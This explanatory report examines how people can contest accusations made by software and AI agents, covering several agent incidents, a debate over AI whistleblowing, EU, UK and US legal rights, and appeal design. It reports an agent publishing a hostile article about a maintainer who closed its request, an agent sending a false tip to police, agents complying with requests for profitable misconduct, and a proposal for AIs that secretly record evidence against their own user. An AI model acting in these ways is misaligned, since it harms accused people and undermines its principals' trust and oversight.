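The log of what the agent did is the better evidence, but different people hold different parts of the evidence. The user set the task, the operator set up the agent and wrote its standing instructions, and the developer trained the model. Suppose a payment system suspects fraud and blocks an agent that is buying a train ticket. The user can confirm that she asked for the ticket, and the operator can produce the log. If the agent bought the wrong ticket or tried to get round the block, the developer may have to explain why. The agent has no account of its own to lose, and none of the three could easily answer the whole accusation alone.

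Shambaugh closed the matplotlib request because it came from an agent, and he did not allege that the agent had broken any other rule. The agent's operator, who could have objected on its behalf, stayed anonymous, and the agent's article took the place of an appeal. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This made it hard for any of the developers to explain the article.

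In the Philadelphia case, the developer, Anthropic, told the police about the tip on 7 October and planned to publish a report on it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). But a developer that investigates its own model holds most of the evidence and has a reputation to protect. In a follow-up letter about the security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions. It asked for the instructions given to the models, what their reasoning showed, and whether there had been any incidents beyond the three known ones, which there had.

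Blaming the agent may also excuse the person who wanted the misconduct. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, by Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which people were more likely to ask an AI agent than a human one for profitable misconduct, and AI agents were more likely to comply. In the paper's own experiment, people told an agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy in reporting die rolls, at a possible cost to a charity, so an agent that misreported the rolls was acting on priorities a person had set.

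### Whether machines should report wrongdoing

Purcell and colleagues conclude that third-party observers who can report misconduct can limit its harm, which raises the question of whether AI systems should also be able to report it. astrangeattractor argues that they should, at least inside AI companies. As AI does more of the research, employees may no longer see enough of the work to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules. AI systems have access to the files and messages, and they do not risk their careers by speaking up. Telling the user is not always enough, since the user may be the culprit.

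The essay proposes that companies give AI systems an official reporting channel and train them to use it with care. In one example, an AI notices that somebody has removed three cases from a safety test with the note "remove flaky tests". The AI should check the records before reporting this. It would find that two senior engineers had approved the change and that better tests had replaced the old ones, so it should not file a report.

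One objection to letting AI systems report wrongdoing is that they often lack context. An AI system often cannot call a colleague to ask what a memo meant, and someone who wants to ruin a rival could plant a false memo for it to find. Astrangeattractor accepts that AI reports could include an enormous number of false positives, create a culture of mistrust and give malicious people a way to damage colleagues' careers. Anthropic's advice to keep its models away from situations that might prompt a report reflects similar concerns about mistaken reports.

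The two positions mostly concern different kinds of report, so they disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic warns about an agent that contacts outsiders on its own initiative, while astrangeattractor mainly wants a flag that goes to people whose job is to check it. The evidence supports the flag much more than it supports contacting outsiders. No published test shows how often an agent's accusations would be right in a real workplace, and the Philadelphia tip and the article about Shambaugh both went straight to outsiders.

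An internal channel could still be unfair to the accused. In another of the essay's examples, the AI keeps doing a suspected user's work as if nothing had happened while recording evidence where she cannot see it. Police investigators do much the same, since a warning could let a thief destroy the evidence. But the proposal does not specify when she would learn of the report or be able to explain the files. astrangeattractor wants companies to act on such reports as little as possible until they know how reliable the reports are. That protects innocent employees only if their managers can read an accusation without treating the person it names differently.

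## Rights to contest a machine accusation and whether people use them

People need six things to contest a machine accusation: notice, reasons, access to the evidence, a chance to reply, a different decision-maker and a remedy. For example, an employee whom an AI system has secretly reported to her managers cannot respond until somebody tells her about the report. Each of the hypothetical cases below lacks one of the six.

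### What contesting requires

People can't contest an accusation they don't know about. Amira's bank uses software to look for money laundering. It flags three transfers from her aunt, and the bank closes her account with a letter calling this a "commercial decision". Amira complains about poor service because she doesn't know she has been accused. Banks often have a legal duty to keep such suspicions secret so that real launderers cannot hide their money, but the secrecy can also keep innocent customers from responding to the suspicion.

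Ben delivers meals for an app that suspends him for "irregular activity". He sends in his licence and insurance papers. The software had flagged him for finishing deliveries faster than its map allowed. Had the app told him this, he could have explained that he cycles through a park.

**Access to the evidence.** Chloe knows that a supermarket's camera system reported her for leaving with a bottle of wine she hadn't scanned. She remembers handing it back to an assistant, and the video would show this, but the shop deletes its videos after 30 days and takes six weeks to answer her request for the video.

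Dev's electricity use halves while he is in hospital, and his supplier's software reports that he has tampered with the meter. The online form lets him admit it or ask to pay in instalments, but it has no space for him to explain why his use fell.

An appeal to a new reviewer is little use if the reviewer can see only the original evidence. For example, hospital software flags Elena, a nurse, for opening the records of a patient on another ward. Her appeal goes to a manager who has never heard of the case, but he sees only the access log and the flag, not the rota, which would show that she was covering for a colleague that night.

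An insurer's software marks Farid's claim as fraudulent. The insurer later admits the mistake and pays him, but it has already put his name in a database that other insurers check, and they refuse to cover him. To remedy a false accusation, the accuser has to get the correction to everyone who received the accusation.

A person may need all six. If each worked for nine in ten innocent people, and the failures were independent, all six would work for only about 53% of them (0.9⁶).

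Replies also matter more when software makes the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials who deal with the public can consider someone's circumstances while they are deciding. An algorithm decides from the data it has, and anything else comes up only afterwards. An inspector might have heard about Dev's stay in hospital on the doorstep, but with an algorithm it becomes grounds for an appeal.

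### EU data protection law

The main European right to contest a machine's decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or national or EU law authorises them. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. That human must have the competence and authority to change the result.

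When a law authorises an automated decision, that law must provide its own safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions detecting fraud and tax evasion as a possible reason for such a law. People accused of fraud by a state's software may therefore have to look for their rights in national law.

The word "solely" excludes many machine accusations, because a person often decides whether to impose the penalty. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

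By the same reasoning, a fraud flag could count as a decision if officials almost always follow it, but the court did not say what percentage of flags they would have to follow. In von Schenk and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, people who had paid for the program's verdict arguably drew strongly on it, while those who received it without asking did not. The same software could therefore make decisions in one office and give advice in another, and an accused person would need the office's records to show which.

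Article 22 is also based on the assumption that human checks protect people. The more seriously an official checks a flag, the less likely the article is to apply and give the accused a right to contest the decision. That would make sense if human checks made accusations more reliable, but in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, reviewers who were free to overrule the classifier made its verdicts less accurate.

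A second ruling, in February 2025, involved a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might help to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

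Such an explanation could tell Ben in one sentence that the app would not have flagged him if each delivery had taken two minutes longer. It would help a student less if an AI-writing detector had flagged her essay, because the score comes from patterns across the whole text. The ruling interprets the GDPR's right of access, which guarantees this kind of explanation only for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If a professor reads the essay and reaches his own conclusion, the student may get a copy of her data but no explanation of how the detector scored her essay.

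### The EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers flags that a human confirms. It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its developer.

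Annex III lists the high-risk systems, including software that watches for forbidden behaviour during tests, helps decide whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, or monitors workers. It doesn't include ordinary social media moderation, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Remote proctoring software would probably qualify, but a detector that checks coursework might not, because the entry on forbidden behaviour refers to tests.

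It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems on the Annex III list, these rules now start on 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the change delayed only particular obligations and not the general starting date. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027.

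If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office that keeps its current fraud software unchanged might have several more years before it has to explain its decisions to anyone under the Act. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them is also postponed, so even if the right to an explanation already exists, many people won't know there is a system to ask about.

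### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions about people without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result.

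These safeguards cover decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". They would still apply if an official clicked "confirm" without opening the file, but not if the official investigated the flag. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

The British and EU rules protect people more from software that acts alone than from officials who trust software too much. The EU's Digital Services Act handles this better because it entitles social media users to reasons and an appeal whether a person or a program imposed the penalty.

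### A proposed American rule of evidence

In the Horizon prosecutions, English courts started from a presumption that computers work properly. Draft Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would instead require whoever offers certain AI output at trial to show that it is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules, was concerned that a program could contain hidden errors and that nobody can cross-examine it.

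The rule would apply when a party offers AI output, without an expert witness, that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party would have to show that the output would help the judge or jury, rested on enough data and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The committee's May 2026 draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

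Rule 707 would still apply if a person merely passed on a machine's flag. For example, it would cover a facial recognition match between a defendant and a shoplifter if the security guard who testified about it had only pressed the button and did not know how the system worked. If an expert witness relied on the software, the existing Rule 702 would already require the court to check its reliability.

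The redraft might do little to help someone in a sub-postmaster's position. An earlier version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, which most commentators thought too broad. The redraft covers only AI, defined as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program that wrongly adds up a branch's takings may do none of these. The rule would also apply only in court, although a defendant who knew that a judge would probably exclude a flag could more easily refuse a plea bargain.

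The rule was still a draft in late 2026. In May the committee decided not to advance it until hearing from technology experts. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it agreed in June and sent the draft back for further study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium that was due to consider whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

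The table compares what the four sets of rules offer someone like Chloe or Dev.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | UK rules | Draft Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | No (separate duty from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, before the trial |
| Reasons | On request | On request | Information about the decision | Usually, from an expert |
| Evidence | Her own data | No | Her own data | Judge considers what she received |
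| Reply | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in court |
| Different decider | A human | No | A human | A judge |
| Remedy | Correction of data, or damages from a court | None of its own | Correction of data, or damages from a court | Judge excludes the output |
| Covers a flag that a human confirms | Only if the human relies heavily on it | Yes | Only if the human's part is not meaningful | Yes, if the human is not an expert |

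### Whether people say they would sue

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report by the American research organisation RAND, argues that lawsuits can hold someone responsible for a bad algorithmic decision only if the law allows a challenge, judges and jurors are willing to find fault, and the people harmed are willing to sue. People might be less willing to sue over an algorithm's decision because they cannot tell who is responsible for the algorithm or how it works.

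They tested this with a representative sample of 5,000 Americans, who read two stories. In one, a well-qualified applicant was not hired after an assessment of their résumé and video interview. In the other, which drew on cases such as Michigan's MiDAS, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim as possible fraud. For each story, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to a version with an AI algorithm or one with human staff, and the text was otherwise the same.

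Respondents were more likely to see errors and a lack of transparency in the algorithm's decisions than in the humans', but they did not consistently rate either as more biased. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against the algorithm's decision, and the researchers found little sign that using an algorithm would deter people from doing so.

Non-Hispanic white respondents marked the algorithm down more than other respondents did on fairness, accuracy and transparency. As in Miller and Keiser's study of traffic cameras, minority respondents may be comparing the algorithm with officials they have less reason to trust.

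The experiment is better evidence about jurors than about the accused. Respondents in the benefits story knew that the claimant was eligible, as a jury might by the end of a trial. They did not have to find a lawyer, miss work or risk losing. Under Robodebt, where people did face such burdens, fewer than one in 300 debts led to a first appeal. Treyger and colleagues see the stated willingness to sue as a possible basis for accountability if the law gives people clear rights, but it shows only that algorithms don't make people much more reluctant to sue than they already are.

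Some of that reluctance is reasonable. An appeal pays off for someone who expects to win a sum V with probability q, at a cost c, when

q × V > c

Robodebt refunds averaged nearly A$2,000, and the tribunal set aside 34% of the debts it ruled on, so an appeal was worth about A$680 on average. If someone needed five days to find old payslips and prepare, she would earn about A$136 a day for stressful work with an uncertain result. An appeal that exposed the fault in the scheme could have helped more than 400,000 people, but the person who brought it would have received only her own refund. There will therefore be too few appeals even when everyone understands their rights.

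### What makes a process seem fair

In an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023), 267 people judged an algorithm's decision on a loan. Explanations improved ratings of how well the process informed people, and a way to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure. Having a person check the cases where the AI was least confident had no detectable effect. In Dong and colleagues' British survey, though, a right to appeal did not make people more willing to let an AI decide.

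The 2025 study by Yurrita and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined the human's role more closely. It is one of the few experiments about software that detects rule-breaking, and it used a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. The researchers first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to holidaymakers. The interviewees cared about whether a human was involved, whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data came from public sources.

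The researchers then varied all three in an online experiment with 223 people. Only the human's involvement clearly mattered. Participants rated a human working with an AI as more capable and benevolent than an AI alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who rated the decider higher on ability and integrity also tended to rate the process as fairer. The researchers conclude that human involvement may make a process seem fairer by raising these two ratings. They randomised the human's involvement but not the ratings, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that human involvement raised the ratings.

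The difference from the 2023 result may come from what the human does. Yurrita and colleagues note that human involvement had no significant effect in two earlier experiments where the person only supervised the algorithm. In another study, the procedure could seem fairer when a person used the algorithm's output as advice, at least for simple tasks. The Delft experiment did not vary who the human was, so it can't show whether an accused landlord would prefer an experienced inspector to a junior clerk, or an outsider to a city employee.

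Adding a human seems to improve people's opinion of a process, at least in some designs, whether or not it makes the accusations more accurate.

### The argument from acceptance to legitimacy

Organisations that use such software sometimes point to how few people object. The Australian government did this when it defended Robodebt. The argument behind that defence is simple:

1. People accept these accusations, since most of them pay and few appeal.
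2. If people accept a system's accusations, the system is legitimate.
3. Therefore these systems are legitimate.

Most of the objections concern the first premise. Someone like Amira doesn't appeal because she doesn't know she has been accused. Someone with a A$2,000 debt may think an appeal would cost more than it was worth. In Michigan, the agency classed people who missed its questionnaire as fraudsters by default. None of these people accepted the accusation, except in the sense that they didn't object.

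People's failure to appeal is evidence that a system is sound only to the extent that it is more common under sound systems than unsound ones. Under Robodebt, people did not appeal at least 99.7% of debts. If they would have left 99.9% unappealed in a sound scheme, their failure to appeal would multiply the odds that the scheme was sound by only 99.9/99.7, or 1.002. The Dartmouth confessions were weak evidence for the same reason.

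A defender could instead measure acceptance by asking people whether the system is fair. This avoids treating silence as acceptance, but people tend to approve of procedures whose results they like, as the Facebook users in Pan and colleagues' study did. The Delft results suggest that agreeing with the holiday rental policy also made people see its enforcement as fairer, probably by making them think better of the decider's integrity. Most respondents in a general survey are bystanders, so their approval is weak evidence of how a system treats the people it accuses.

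The second premise has a different problem, because "legitimate" can mean two things. If it means perceived legitimacy, the premise is nearly true by definition, but the conclusion is only that people approve. If it means normative legitimacy, the Horizon prosecutions show that the premise is false.

An agency that collects debts or enforces exam rules needs people to see it as legitimate because it depends on most of them cooperating voluntarily. If they stop thinking that it is entitled to decide, they may hide information, ignore its letters or contest everything, which makes even correct accusations hard to enforce. Treyger and colleagues similarly write that algorithms need some public acceptance to work in a democracy. On this view, an institution that ignores what people accept could become unable to protect anyone, including the victims of fraud and cheating.

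This shows that acceptance is necessary, and so worth caring about, but not that it is sufficient. It can also tempt an institution to raise acceptance in the easiest way. If a human's name on the letter makes people feel better, an agency could add one without giving that person time to read the file. Acceptance is better evidence that a system is good when people would have rejected a bad one. For that, they must know the error rate and the reasons for the system's decisions, be able to object easily, and include people the system has accused. A survey of wrongly flagged people who had won their appeals might be the hardest test, because they know the system can fail and have seen how it corrects its errors.

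### The cost of easy appeals

An easy appeals process is also easy for guilty people to use. If an appeal is free and suspends the penalty, anyone who owes money has a reason to appeal, if only to pay later. Too many appeals leave reviewers less time for each one, which hurts innocent people most because they are the ones who need a careful reading.

Suppose a city's software flags 10,000 people, 500 of them innocent, and reviewers have 2,100 hours for appeals. The table shows how three hypothetical arrangements might work.

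| Arrangement | Innocent people who appeal | Guilty people who appeal | Time for each appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free appeal that suspends the fine | 450 | 5,700 | 20 minutes |
| Appeal with a fee | 200 | 950 | 110 minutes |
| Free appeal, with evidence in the notice and interest on late fines | 450 | 950 | 90 minutes |

The fee gives reviewers the most time for each case but leaves 300 innocent people without a hearing, and they would probably be the poorest. The third arrangement tries to discourage only the guilty. A driver who receives a clear photograph of her own car in a bus lane has little reason to appeal, but one who receives a photograph of a different car can point out the mistake. Charging interest removes most of the benefit of delaying payment, and an innocent person who wins pays none of it. People might not behave this way, but the r/pics experiment on Reddit suggests that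 an appeal process can be designed to reduce the number of appeals without losing many good cases.

Suspending a penalty during an appeal is safer for some accusations than for others. A city can wait three months to collect a fine, but a platform that waits three months to restrict an account sending abusive messages to children could allow serious harm. The platform could instead restrict the account at once and put the appeal at the front of the queue.

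Appeals by guilty people can also be worthwhile. A claimant who did hide some income may owe only half of what the software calculated, and a driver who did run a red light may have been making way for an ambulance. An organisation that gets more appeals than it can handle can also send fewer accusations. Having to pay for a proper review of each appeal gives it a reason to drop its weakest flags before accusing anyone.
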